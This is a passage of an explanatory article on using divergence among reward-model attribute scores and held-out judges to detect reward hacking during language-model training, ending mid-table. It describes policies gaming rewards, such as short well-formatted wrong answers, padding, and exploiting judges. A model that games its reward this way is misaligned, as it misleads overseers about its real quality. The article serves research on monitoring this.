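# Divergence among attribute reward scores as an early warning of reward hacking

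## Reward hacking and reward models that score several attributes

Reward hacking happens when training keeps raising a system's score while the quality that the score stands for stalls or falls. Language models are prone to it because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so developers train them to raise a substitute score, usually one given by a second model called a reward model. Some reward models score several named qualities of an answer, such as correctness, coherence and verbosity (wordiness), and combine those scores into a total. If a language model has found a way to raise its reward without answering better, the separate scores may diverge while the total shows no sign of a problem. An engineer who monitors the separate scores might then catch the problem early enough to stop the run.

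### Training against a learned reward

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the standard procedure as a loop. The policy, which is the language model being trained, writes an answer to a prompt, or more often a batch of answers. A reward model scores each complete answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. The loop then repeats with new prompts. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used algorithm, takes each answer's score, subtracts the mean score of all the answers to the same prompt, and divides by their standard deviation, so a score matters only relative to the others in its group.

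Commercial developers work in much the same way. In its account of a 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, OpenAI says that it rates each response with reward signals from several sources, and that the weighting of those signals shapes the model's final behavior.

The policy does not start from nothing. It begins as a capable model, and developers keep a frozen copy of that starting point, the reference policy, to limit how far training can pull the policy away from it. The usual objective is

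$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

where x is a prompt, y an answer sampled from the policy π, and r the reward. The second term is a penalty for drift. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. In practice, engineers estimate it by taking the log-probability that the policy assigns to its own answer and subtracting the log-probability that the reference policy assigns to the same text. A larger λ keeps the policy closer to home. According to Lambert, most implementations as of 2026 include this penalty, though some of the experiments on reward hacking leave it out.

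### The curve that reward hacking leaves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when the loop runs for a long time. Human ratings would have cost too much for the number of measurements they wanted, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. It labelled pairs of answers, and they used the labels to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against one of the small models and scored its answers with both that model and the large one. The small model's score is the proxy reward, which training optimizes, and the large model's score is the gold score, the best available estimate of true quality.

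At first the two rise together. Then the gold score peaks and begins to fall, while the proxy reward goes on climbing. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score under reinforcement learning follows

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here α determines the early gains, and β determines how soon further optimization reduces them. The formula breaks down very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite. Quality peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the derivative is zero, so a reward model with a smaller β can be optimized against further before quality declines. Larger proxy models had smaller values of β.

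Noise in the proxy would not by itself produce this shape. If the proxy reward were the gold score plus independent random error, the gold score would still rise with the proxy under fairly mild assumptions, only more slowly. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the policy moving into kinds of answers that were absent from the reward model's training data. In their example, longer answers are always better in the training data, so the reward model learns to score longer answers higher without limit, and the policy keeps lengthening its answers past the point where length helps. Lambert distinguishes this from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. A policy that hacks its reward gets better at raising the proxy even on new prompts, but the proxy doesn't measure what it was meant to.

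The drift penalty did not solve the problem in these experiments either. It made the gold score level off earlier, much as stopping the run early would have done, but did not raise the score at a given distance from the starting policy. The authors warn that this result may depend on their settings. Their gold score is also a model's output, and the experiment does not measure any mismatch between that output and what people want.

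The same pattern has since appeared with rubric rewards. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports it, and *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder form in which the reference score levels off. Someone running ordinary training sees only the proxy score, which rises both before and after the reference score peaks. This is why a warning based on the reward's own component scores is of interest.

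### Several attribute heads on one network

A conventional reward model learns from pairs of answers in which a rater has marked the better one, and it returns a single number. A multi-attribute reward model learns from ratings of individual qualities instead. The best-documented design is ArmoRM, which Wang, Xiong and colleagues built on the 8-billion-parameter language model Llama 3 (*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, 2024).

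A shared network reads the prompt and the answer together and condenses them into a list of numbers, the feature vector f(x, y). On top of it sits a simple linear layer with one output for each quality. Each output is an attribute head. Training minimizes the squared distance between the heads' predictions and the ratings in the data:

$$\min_{\theta, w}\; \mathbb{E}\,\big\| w^{\top} f_{\theta}(x, y) - \mathbf{r} \big\|^2$$

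where **r** is the vector of ratings, θ stands for the parameters of the shared network and w for those of the heads. For ArmoRM itself, Wang and colleagues left the shared network as it was and trained only the final layer. It has 19 heads, drawn from eight data sets. Five come from a collection named HelpSteer and cover helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Others score truthfulness, honesty, safety, and the style and readability of code. Most answers in the merged data carry ratings for only a few of the 19 qualities, and the loss skips the missing ones.

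Reinforcement learning needs a single reward, so ArmoRM combines the head scores in a weighted sum. Fixed weights would give each attribute the same importance whether the prompt asks for help with algebra or for something dangerous. ArmoRM therefore has a gating layer, a small network that takes only the prompt as input and produces 19 non-negative weights that sum to one. It can give more weight to the safety head for a risky prompt and to the heads related to helpfulness for a mathematical one.

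Wang and colleagues also found that most of their attributes correlated strongly with verbosity, so wordier answers tended to score higher on nearly everything. They corrected for this by subtracting a multiple of the verbosity score from each head's score, choosing the multiple so that the correlation vanished on a reference data set. This correction matters for anyone who wants to read the heads separately, but it does not guarantee that the correlation will stay at zero once training has moved the policy's answers away from that data set.

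### Rubrics marked criterion by criterion

The other kind of multi-attribute reward is a checklist. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a strong language model write a separate rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each training prompt, with a reference answer as a guide. During training a judge model, here called the training judge, reads each answer and marks every criterion as met (1) or not met (0). The reward is the weighted fraction of criteria met:

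$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{j} w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j} w_j}$$

where c_j is the mark on criterion j and w_j its weight. Gunjal and colleagues gave a weight of 1.0 to criteria labelled Essential, 0.7 to Important ones, 0.3 to Optional ones and 0.9 to Pitfalls, which they worded positively ("avoids misinformation") so that a good answer earns the credit.

Lambert reprints a typical rubric for a prompt from a museum curator who wants five obscure artifacts for an exhibition. One criterion requires exactly five artifacts, another requires each to come from a different culture and period, and a third requires a well-organized and coherent answer. The first two are specific to this kind of prompt, but the third could appear in almost any rubric. Yang and colleagues point out that such generic criteria are easy to exploit. For example, a policy can satisfy "well-organized" by opening every answer with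 a bulleted summary, whatever the content.

The weighted fraction also lets an answer make up for missing some criteria by meeting others. Suppose a rubric has two criteria at each of the weights 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3. An answer that meets only the two Essential criteria scores 0.5, and so does an answer that misses both but meets the other four. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested this in medicine by editing an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recording the change in reward. Naming an extra item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important piece of advice lowered the reward by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

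Gunjal and colleagues also tested a rubric reward in which the judge sees the whole rubric and gives a single rating from 1 to 10. This version performed best overall in their experiments, but a developer who uses it has no criterion scores for a divergence alarm unless the judge also scores the criteria separately for monitoring. Rubric criteria are also harder to track than attribute heads. A correctness head scores every answer to every prompt, so its average can be plotted over training, whereas a criterion about museum artifacts applies to only a handful of prompts, and someone has to sort criteria into types before plotting a similar curve.

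### Internal and external divergence

Internal divergence means that the attribute scores inside the training reward move apart, relative to their baseline pattern. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on mathematics with equally weighted rewards for giving a correct answer, using the required format and keeping to a length limit. Between steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while the accuracy reward fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The model had learned to write short, properly formatted, wrong answers.

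The damage also appeared on test problems. For one of the models, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, training with fixed weights cut accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark from 86.4% to 72.0% and raised format compliance from 47.6% to 96.6%. The total reward could not have revealed this, since a correct but badly formatted answer can earn the same total as a wrong but well-formatted one. However, these three rewards were simple rules, and the accuracy rule checked answers against a known solution, which a learned correctness head does not have.

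The words "relative to their baseline pattern" matter in the definition because attribute scores sit on different scales and improve at different speeds even in a sound run. Yuan and colleagues note that a policy may master format and length before it gets better at mathematics, so a widening gap can be an ordinary stage of learning. In their example, the fall in accuracy is the cause for alarm.

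External divergence occurs when the attribute or criterion scores from the training reward move away from those of a held-out judge, an evaluator whose scores never enter that reward. For example, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes a model trained on medical rubrics that answered a parent's message, "My baby has a fever," with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physician-written criteria for the case. One criterion was that the advice to seek care should not be buried in text.

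On about a quarter of the physician criteria before training, and nearly half after it, a judge from the training judge's model family passed answers that the held-out judge failed. The choice of criteria also mattered. When the held-out judge did all the scoring, coverage of detailed rubrics like those used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while the score on the physician criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

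Monitoring internal divergence takes little extra compute because the training run already produces the numbers, while monitoring external divergence requires extra evaluations. Both differ from ensemble disagreement, which is the spread among several reward models that all estimate the same quantity.

Using divergence among attribute scores as a warning of reward hacking assumes that a trick that raises one score should lower another. For example, padding might raise a helpfulness score but should lower the coherence score. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* that a policy scored on several attributes has to balance them, and cannot gain by raising helpfulness while ignoring verbosity. They trained a reward model with one head for overall preference and others for attributes, all on a shared network. Policies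 optimized against it reached higher gold scores than those trained on the alternatives.

That is only indirect support, because the experiment was about preventing reward hacking and did not use the gaps between heads as a warning. A version that took its reward from the overall head alone also did about as well as one that averaged in the attribute scores. The benefit may therefore have come from what the shared network learned from the attribute ratings, rather than from conflict between attribute scores during optimization.

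A hack may raise every attribute score at once, in which case divergence would not reveal it. Wang and colleagues had to correct for a correlation between scores and verbosity, which suggests that a policy could raise most of the scores together by writing longer responses. Heads on a shared network also use the same features, so a response that wrongly raises one score may well raise the others.

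## Computing a divergence signal from the attribute scores themselves

Internal divergence is a departure from the normal pattern of attribute scores, so an engineer has to record that pattern before reinforcement learning begins. The engineer scores the reference policy's answers with every attribute head, notes the level and variability of each score and the correlations among them, and repeats the scoring on later versions of the policy. This requires only the two policies, the reward model and a set of prompts, with no human ratings or second judge.

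### From raw scores to standardized scores

The first step is to choose a few hundred prompts that stay the same for the whole run and are never used for training. They should cover uses that are rare or missing in the training prompts. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) built a reward from attribute heads and trained a policy on it with PPO (proximal policy optimization, another common reinforcement learning algorithm). Correctness had the largest weight in that reward, yet the policy's score on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of truthfulness, fell from 0.60 to 0.56. They suspect that the training prompts contained too few multiple-choice questions. Monitoring prompts from the same source would have the same gap.

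Next, the reference policy writes answers to these prompts and the reward model scores them. For each head k, the engineer computes the mean μ_k and the standard deviation σ_k of the scores, and from then on converts every raw score r_k to

$$z_k(x,y) = \frac{r_k(x,y) - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

The reference policy now averages zero on every head. If a later version averages 1.2 on the helpfulness head, its answers score, on average, 1.2 baseline standard deviations higher than the reference policy's. The values of μ_k and σ_k must stay fixed, because recomputing them at each checkpoint (each saved version of the policy) would reset every average to zero and erase the signal.

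Training a head on comparisons between answers only fixes the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so any amount f(x) that depends only on the prompt can be added without changing a preference. As Wang, Dong and colleagues point out, a score of 4 on one prompt may be no better than a 2 on another. With a fixed prompt set, f(x) cancels out of any change in the average score. But it still inflates σ_k, which makes real movements look small, so for these heads σ_k should measure the spread among several answers to the same prompt.

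Before training, the engineer also records the baseline correlation matrix R₀, which holds the correlation between every pair of heads across the reference policy's answers. At each training checkpoint, the policy answers the same prompts with the same sampling settings, and the same reward model scores the answers. With 400 prompts and one answer to each, chance moves a standardized average by roughly 0.05. With little extra compute, the engineer can score a fresh batch of answers from the reference policy to see how large each statistic gets when the policy has not changed.

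The same procedure works for rubrics once the criteria are sorted into types, with pass rates in place of head scores. Sorting them by difficulty as well as by subject may help. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes a failure in which a policy satisfies easy criteria instead of the one that matters. If that happens, the pass rates of easy and hard criteria should diverge.

### Correlations among attributes in ordinary answers

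HelpSteer2 gives some idea of what a normal pattern looks like. It contains 21,362 answers that human annotators rated from 0 to 4 on five attributes. The table also shows correlations from HelpSteer, the data set that HelpSteer2 replaced.

| Attribute | Mean rating, HelpSteer2 | Standard deviation, HelpSteer2 | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
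| Helpfulness | 2.87 | 1.27 | 1 | 1 |
| Correctness | 2.96 | 1.27 | 0.853 | 0.943 |
| Coherence | 3.64 | 0.65 | 0.635 | 0.498 |
| Complexity | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.236 | 0.181 |
| Verbosity | 2.00 | 0.76 | 0.256 | 0.060 |

The means show why raw gaps are uninformative. Coherence is nearly two points above complexity in ordinary data, and nobody has hacked anything.

The correlations determine how unusual a given gap is. If two standardized scores have correlation ρ, their difference has a standard deviation of √(2(1 − ρ)). For helpfulness and correctness this is 0.34, so a one-unit gap on a single answer is about three standard deviations. For helpfulness and coherence it is 1.00, so a one-unit gap is unremarkable.

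These are correlations among human ratings, and a reward model's heads can behave differently. For example, human raters in HelpSteer2 scored wordier answers almost no higher for helpfulness, whereas most of ArmoRM's attributes correlated strongly with verbosity. Heads on one network may also correlate more strongly with each other because they share features. An engineer should therefore compute R₀ from the heads that the run will use.

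Correlations can also change without any reinforcement learning. The correlation of coherence with helpfulness fell from 0.635 in HelpSteer to 0.498 in HelpSteer2. Wang, Dong and colleagues attribute this to stronger models, whose answers were nearly all coherent, so coherence no longer separated good answers from bad. Factual accuracy then mattered more, and its correlation with helpfulness rose. Better annotation may also have contributed, since HelpSteer2 used at least three annotators for each answer and HelpSteer only one. Still, a policy whose answers genuinely become more coherent during training could produce the same shift.

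### Four statistics

The simplest statistic is the spread of the standardized averages. If z̄_k(t) is the average on head k at checkpoint t, and z̄(t) is the mean of these averages over all K heads, the spread is

$$S(t) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\big(\bar z_k(t) - \bar z(t)\big)^2}$$

This measure is zero when every head's score has moved by the same amount. It is easy to plot and explain, but it treats a gap between two nearly identical heads the same as a gap between two unrelated ones.

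The difference in slopes measures recent movement instead of total movement. The engineer fits a straight line to each head's last few averages and subtracts the smallest slope from the largest. This can reveal a head that has just turned downward but is still above its starting value, a change the spread would show late or not at all. However, slopes are noisier than levels, and the window has to suit the speed of the failure. In the mathematics run that Yuan and colleagues describe, accuracy collapsed within five steps, and a line fitted over fifty steps would have obscured the collapse.

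Averages can also hide a change in how the scores relate to one another. To detect this, the engineer recomputes the correlation matrix at each checkpoint and compares it with R₀, for instance by taking the root mean square of the changes over all pairs of heads. Suppose helpfulness and correctness normally rise and fall together from answer to answer, but their correlation drops from 0.9 to 0.4 while both averages keep rising. Some answers are now scoring high on helpfulness without scoring high on correctness. This statistic needs more data than the others. With 500 answers, a true correlation of 0.50 can easily be estimated at anywhere from 0.43 to 0.56. ArmoRM's 19 heads form 171 pairs, so several will appear to have changed by chance. A correlation also weakens when one of the scores stops varying, as happened with coherence in HelpSteer2.

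Mahalanobis distance measures how far a set of scores is from the baseline while allowing for the normal correlations:

$$D(t) = \sqrt{\bar z(t)^{\top} R_0^{-1}\, \bar z(t)}$$

Here z̄(t) is the list of standardized averages. A gap between two heads that usually agree adds more to D than an equal gap between unrelated heads. But inverting R₀ magnifies noise when some heads are nearly copies of each other, so when there are many heads, it is usually necessary to merge some of them or smooth the matrix.

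*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses this distance to detect reward hacking, but applies it to a reward model's internal features rather than to attribute scores. It measures how far each answer lies from the starting policy's answers in those features. Across 4 language models and 15 data sets, hacked answers appeared as clear outliers. The paper measures severity as the share of answers beyond a distance that fewer than 1% of normal answers should exceed, and proposes this share as a signal for stopping a run early.

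This has not been tested on attribute scores. In a design such as ArmoRM, the scores are linear functions of the features, so their Mahalanobis distance can never exceed the distance in the full feature space. Hacked answers might therefore stand out in the features but look ordinary in the scores.

### A worked example

Suppose a reward model has heads for helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. The table shows the standardized average scores for two hypothetical training runs after the averages have changed steadily over ten checkpoints. For the Mahalanobis distance, assume that every pair of heads has the same baseline correlation ρ.

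| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Correctness | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Verbosity | −0.4 | 1.3 |
| Mean | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Spread | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| Difference in slopes, per checkpoint | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Mahalanobis distance, ρ = 0 | 1.27 | 2.08 |
| Mahalanobis distance, ρ = 0.5 | 1.68 | 1.48 |
| Mahalanobis distance, ρ = 0.8 | 2.61 | 1.33 |

An alarm based on the spread or the slopes would go off for run A but not for run B, though either run could be reward hacking or real improvement. In run A, the policy may have learned to give shorter, more direct answers, or it may have learned phrases that the helpfulness head scores too highly. In run B, it may be writing fuller and more accurate answers, or it may be padding its answers in a way that inflates all three scores.

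The Mahalanobis distance behaves differently because it also responds to movement that the heads share. With equal correlations, its square separates into two parts:

$$D^2 = \frac{K\,S^2}{1-\rho} + \frac{K\,\bar z^{\,2}}{1+(K-1)\rho}$$

The term with S² comes from the spread and the other from the overall rise. When the heads are unrelated, run B is further from the baseline than run A. As ρ increases, D gives more weight to gaps between the scores and less to a common rise. An engineer who sees D increase should check which term is responsible, because a large common rise is only a sign that the policy has moved far, which also happens in successful training.

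### Why a gap is not proof of a hack

Write each head's score as the true level of the attribute plus an error:

$$r_k = q_k + e_k$$

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a judge's score in a similar way, as true quality plus bias plus random noise. For two attributes k and l, subtraction gives

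$$r_k - r_l = (q_k - q_l) + (e_k - e_l)$$

The gap between two attribute scores can change because the policy has made a real trade-off between the attributes or because it has found a weakness in one head. Each score is the sum of the true attribute and the head's error, so no statistic computed from the scores can separate the two causes. In run A, helpfulness is 1.6 units above verbosity. That gap is equally consistent with answers that really are more helpful and less wordy and with answers of unchanged quality that the helpfulness head now overrates. If the errors grow by the same amount on every head, they cancel and no gap appears.

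Subtracting the reference policy's average score from a head's scores removes constant bias, which is one part of the problem. A head that always scores half a point too high does so both before and during training, so the extra half point cancels. Yang and colleagues treat the gap between two judges in the same way. They interpret only its change during training, not its size, because a fixed bias in either judge shifts that judge's whole curve by a constant.

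The gap that Wang, Hao and colleagues tracked is much easier to interpret. They added a known bias to a judge, such as a bonus for answers that contain self-praise, and plotted the biased score minus the score without the bonus. Both scores contain the same estimate of quality, so subtracting them leaves only the bonus. Subtracting a verbosity score from a correctness score doesn't isolate a bias in this way, because the two scores measure different qualities.

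If no head scores a quality, a decline in that quality cannot create a gap between the attribute scores. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) describes agents that can call a tool before the user has finished speaking. The initial reward covered correctness, thoroughness and brevity but left out timing. Training raised all three but made timing worse, and timing recovered only after a revised reward included it. The attribute scores alone would have looked like those in run B.

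### Ordinary causes of a gap

Developers intend some gaps between attribute scores. A team that trains for brevity expects verbosity to fall, and a team that trains a model to refuse dangerous requests expects safety to rise and helpfulness to fall on those prompts. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) measured such a trade-off in mathematics. One of its methods rewards brevity only when the answer is correct. Compared with training on correctness alone, this method shortened answers by 33% on one model and 44% on another, but the share of problems solved within four attempts fell by 3 to 5 percentage points. Many users would accept that trade-off. Before the run, an engineer should write down which way each head's score is expected to move, so that the alarm covers only unplanned gaps.

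Unequal weights also make the head scores diverge. The HelpSteer2 reward was 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence. If the heads vary as much as the human ratings do, one standard deviation of correctness adds about 3.5 times as much reward as one standard deviation of coherence. Correctness should therefore move further even in a run without reward hacking. Complexity and verbosity have no weight, so they can drift either way without directly changing the reward.

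A small weight doesn't guarantee a small movement, though, because GRPO's division by the standard deviation can cancel the weight, as Li and colleagues point out. If eight answers to a hard problem are all wrong and two of them earn a brevity reward of size w, each of those two gets a standardized reward of 1.73 whether w is 0.1 or 0.5. On such prompts, a component the developers thought minor affects training as strongly as a heavily weighted one would.

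ArmoRM's weights depend on the prompt, so the average safety score over all prompts mixes answers that training pushed toward safety with answers that it did not. Computing the statistics separately for each kind of prompt avoids this. The verbosity correction by Wang, Xiong and colleagues uses a different multiple for each head, so the corrected scores can diverge merely because the policy's answers become longer. An engineer should plot the uncorrected scores as well.

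Finally, the prompts may change while the policy does not. This happens when the head scores are read from training batches instead of a fixed prompt set. Suppose the policy refuses risky prompts, which puts safety one unit above its usual average and helpfulness one unit below. If the share of risky prompts rises from 10% to 30%, average safety rises by 0.2 and average helpfulness falls by 0.2, so the two scores diverge by 0.4 even though the policy has not changed.

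### One limit for each component

An older proposal, *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023), sets a separate limit for each component of the reward rather than comparing the scores with one another. Each limit is the value beyond which raising that component further makes answers worse. Moskovitz and colleagues argued that ordinary early stopping works poorly for composite rewards because the components stop being useful at different times.

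Their policy was GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and its task was to write the next line of an everyday conversation. One reward component was METEOR, which measures how closely the line matches the wording of the real next line. The other recorded whether the two lines had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information. To find the limits, they trained policies on each component alone, with five random seeds and no drift penalty, and tracked an evaluation score. Both times the score rose and then fell, and they set the component's limit to its value when the score peaked.

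Moskovitz and colleagues then combined the data from these runs and fitted a surface that predicted the evaluation score from both components. The surface peaked with METEOR at 0.23 and intent at 0.48, which differ from the peaks found for each component separately. They attribute the shift to correlation between the components.

Their training method adjusted each component's weight during the run to bring that component to its limit and hold it there. Limits from the joint surface gave better results than limits found separately, and raising or lowering the limits by 10% made performance worse. A later version searched for the limits within a single run by periodically checking the evaluation score.

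The experiment did not vary the correlation between the components, so it shows that limits found separately can be wrong, but not that correlation is the reason. The evaluation score averaged six automatic measures of wording and variety and included no human ratings. Moskovitz and colleagues chose those measures so that over-optimizing either component would lower the score.

Monitoring each head against a limit would catch a rise common to all heads, which a divergence statistic can miss. With a limit of 1.0 on every head, run A would exceed it on helpfulness and run B on all three. But finding the limits requires a trusted evaluation score, and internal divergence was meant to avoid the need for one.

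Later researchers have mostly treated the method as a baseline to improve on. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, object that it keeps the policy close to its starting point even where the reward model is still reliable. Li and colleagues adapted it to their mathematics task, where it failed to protect correctness. With it, the smaller of their two main models solved 14.0% of problems within four attempts, compared with 48.1% when trained on correctness alone.

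### Evidence from training runs

As of December 2026, no published paper appears to have tested divergence among attribute scores alone as an alarm, with a stated threshold and a count of correct and false warnings. The closest evidence comes from experiments that tracked reward components separately for other reasons.

Li and colleagues trained language models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on mathematics, averaging a reward for correct answers with a reward for answers shorter than 200 tokens. In the smaller model, the share of short answers rose before correctness fell. By the end, both models gave answers of about nine tokens, essentially a guess in the required format. The smaller model solved 13.8% of problems within four attempts and the larger solved 22.0%, compared with 48.1% and 63.4% when trained on correctness alone. When the second reward was instead for negative answers,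 which are correct on only about 5% of the problems, the share of negative answers also rose before correctness fell.

That order is promising for early warning, because a gap between the components would start to open before the damage was complete. But an alarm triggered only when some score drops below its baseline would have missed the failure. Before training, the larger model solved only 7.6% of the problems within four attempts, so even after the collapse its correctness was above the reference policy's. An alarm on the spread might have caught the failure, since brevity rose much further than correctness, and an alarm on the slopes might have caught correctness turning downward.

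Li and colleagues also explain the collapse with a small mathematical model. A policy can answer carelessly and always earn the secondary reward, answer carefully and earn the correctness reward some of the time, or give a useless answer. If the two rewards count equally, careless answers get a higher average reward, and GRPO moves the policy toward them even if it starts out mostly careful. In one simulation, careful answers succeeded about 90% of the time and the policy began with nine careful answers for every careless one. True quality rose at first, as training eliminated the useless answers, and fell only when careless answers took over. *COPO* (2025) describes the same tendency with rewards for format and correctness. Unequal difficulty therefore creates a gap between the two rewards both in runs that later recover and in runs that collapse.

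As in the experiment by Yuan and colleagues, these rewards were computed by rules, so the correctness score fell when answers became wrong. A learned correctness head could keep rewarding confident wrong answers, in which case the scores might never diverge.

The experiments suggest a way to choose which gap to monitor. Before combining the rewards, Li and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model on each one for 300 steps and measured how far it drifted from the starting policy. In mathematics, the secondary rewards caused between 2.8 and 23 times as much drift per token as correctness did. An engineer could run the same test on attribute heads and watch most closely for a high-drift head's score diverging from a low-drift head's, though nobody appears to have tried this.

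Mahmoud and colleagues propose a stopping signal that requires no outside grading, but they compute it by comparing the policy's behavior with and without the rubric in its prompt, not from attribute scores. *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (2026) describes two training methods that handle reward components separately. GDPO standardizes each component before combining them, and GD²PO discards answers on which the components conflict and gives more weight to prompts on which they agree. Neither method produces a warning signal, and GD²PO could make a divergence signal less useful. A policy that learns mainly from answers on which the components agree has less opportunity to develop a trick that raises one score and lowers another, so its remaining tricks would tend to raise every score together.

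## Comparing attribute scores with judges kept out of training

A held-out judge can help distinguish a hack from a real trade-off and catch a trick that raises every attribute score together, which the attribute scores alone cannot do. Training does not reward the policy for satisfying this judge, so when the training judge's scores rise and the held-out judge's scores on the same answers do not, the policy has probably learned to exploit the training judge.

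*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports an early version of this comparison, which predates rubric rewards. Bai and colleagues split their human comparison data in half and trained a preference model (a reward model that learns from such comparisons) on each half. One model supplied the reward, and the other only scored the resulting policies. Their scores agreed closely until about 150,000 training samples; after that, the model supplying the reward scored the policies higher. Larger preference models were harder to exploit. Bai and colleagues do not regard the test as conclusive, since two models trained on the same kind of data may make the same mistakes. Each model also returned a single number, so the test could not show which quality had declined.

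Bai and colleagues came closer to an attribute comparison when they scored ordinary requests separately from prompts meant to provoke harm. Early in the project, their policies responded to any displeasure from users by recommending therapy. The policy's scores on the harmful prompts had reached the top of the range in the training data, while its scores on ordinary requests were still unremarkable. The researchers concluded that training had pushed harmlessness too far and helpfulness not far enough. However, both sets of scores came from the same preference model. The researchers had also noticed the odd answers already, so the gap helped explain the problem but gave no early warning of it.

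### Grading every answer twice

A rubric lets an engineer compare two judges criterion by criterion. At each checkpoint, the policy answers the fixed monitoring prompts. The training judge and the held-out judge grade the same answers against the same rubrics, with the same grading instructions, so that only the judge differs. Yang and colleagues did this every 20 training steps. They recorded both total scores and the overclaim fraction, which is the share of criteria that the training judge marks as met and the held-out judge marks as not met. Late in training, nearly all the disagreements were of this kind. The opposite kind never exceeded 3.1%. Their held-out judge cost about 20 times as much per token as the training judge, so they used it only at checkpoints.

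A total score can hide where the two judges disagree. Yang and colleagues compared ordinary training with a version that left a random half of the criteria out of the reward at each step, which made the reward harder to exploit. At step 600, the held-out judge passed the ordinary policy on 31.3% of medical criteria about context awareness and the policy trained with omitted criteria on 44.0%. On communication criteria, the two policies passed 35.4% and 35.9%. If the held-out judge can grade only some of the criteria, those about content are therefore a better choice than those about presentation.

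Known correct answers can take the place of the held-out judge. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained policies with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics problems. The reward came from a judge model that was given each proposed solution but not the correct answer. In one of 12 pairings of policy and judge, the share of test answers that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. No pairing gained more than 4 percentage points of accuracy on average. When rewarded for correct answers instead, the larger policy gained 5.4 points, so the judge probably caused its lack of progress under the judge's reward. The smaller policy showed no clear gain even when rewarded for correct answers.

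Accuracy on the training batches did rise in most of these runs, from 24% to 39% in the pairing just described, and an engineer could easily have mistaken this for learning. The policy sampled its answers randomly during training but always chose the most likely next word on the test. Wang found that the rise came mostly from random samples moving closer to the answers the policy already favored.

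The size of the gap between two judges means little without knowing how it has changed since training began. *SeekJudge* (2026), a paper on agents that operate a computer, compares the pass rates given by several reward models with those given by a benchmark's rule-based tests. The pass rate given by one reward model, CUAJudge, rose by 30.1 points during training, but the tests confirmed only 5.1 of them. Another reward model, OS-Themis, was stricter than the tests throughout. Its pass rate was 16.9 points below theirs at the start and 13.9 points below at the end, so an alarm set to sound when the training judge gave the higher pass rate would never have sounded. Yet the tests did not confirm 2.9 of the 7.9 points of progress that OS-Themis reported. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) counts only the rise since step 0, so that mistakes a judge makes from the beginning do not count as hacking.

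### New credits that a panel rejects

Mahmoud and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of this kind. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. For each subject, they trained it once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, keeping all other settings the same. A panel of three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the answers but never supplied rewards.

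Under the weak judge, the training score climbed steeply while the panel's score rose much less and then leveled off. A rising training score mixes real improvement with exploitation, and Mahmoud and colleagues wanted to separate them. They therefore looked only at criteria that the policy had just begun to satisfy according to the training judge. A criterion counts as a new credit at checkpoint t if the training judge marks it as met there but did not at the previous checkpoint, 25 steps earlier. Let A be the set of all new credits across the test prompts, and B the part of that set that all three panel judges mark as not met. If criterion c has weight w, the exploitation rate is

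$$E(t) = \frac{\sum_{c \in B_t} w_c}{\sum_{c \in A_t} w_c}$$

A rate of zero means that every new credit was accepted by at least one panel judge, and a rate of one means that the whole panel rejected all of them. The table shows the results on 300 test prompts in each subject and how often each training judge agreed with the panel's majority about the untrained model's answers.

| Training judge and subject | Agreement with panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
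|---|---|---|
| Weak, medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
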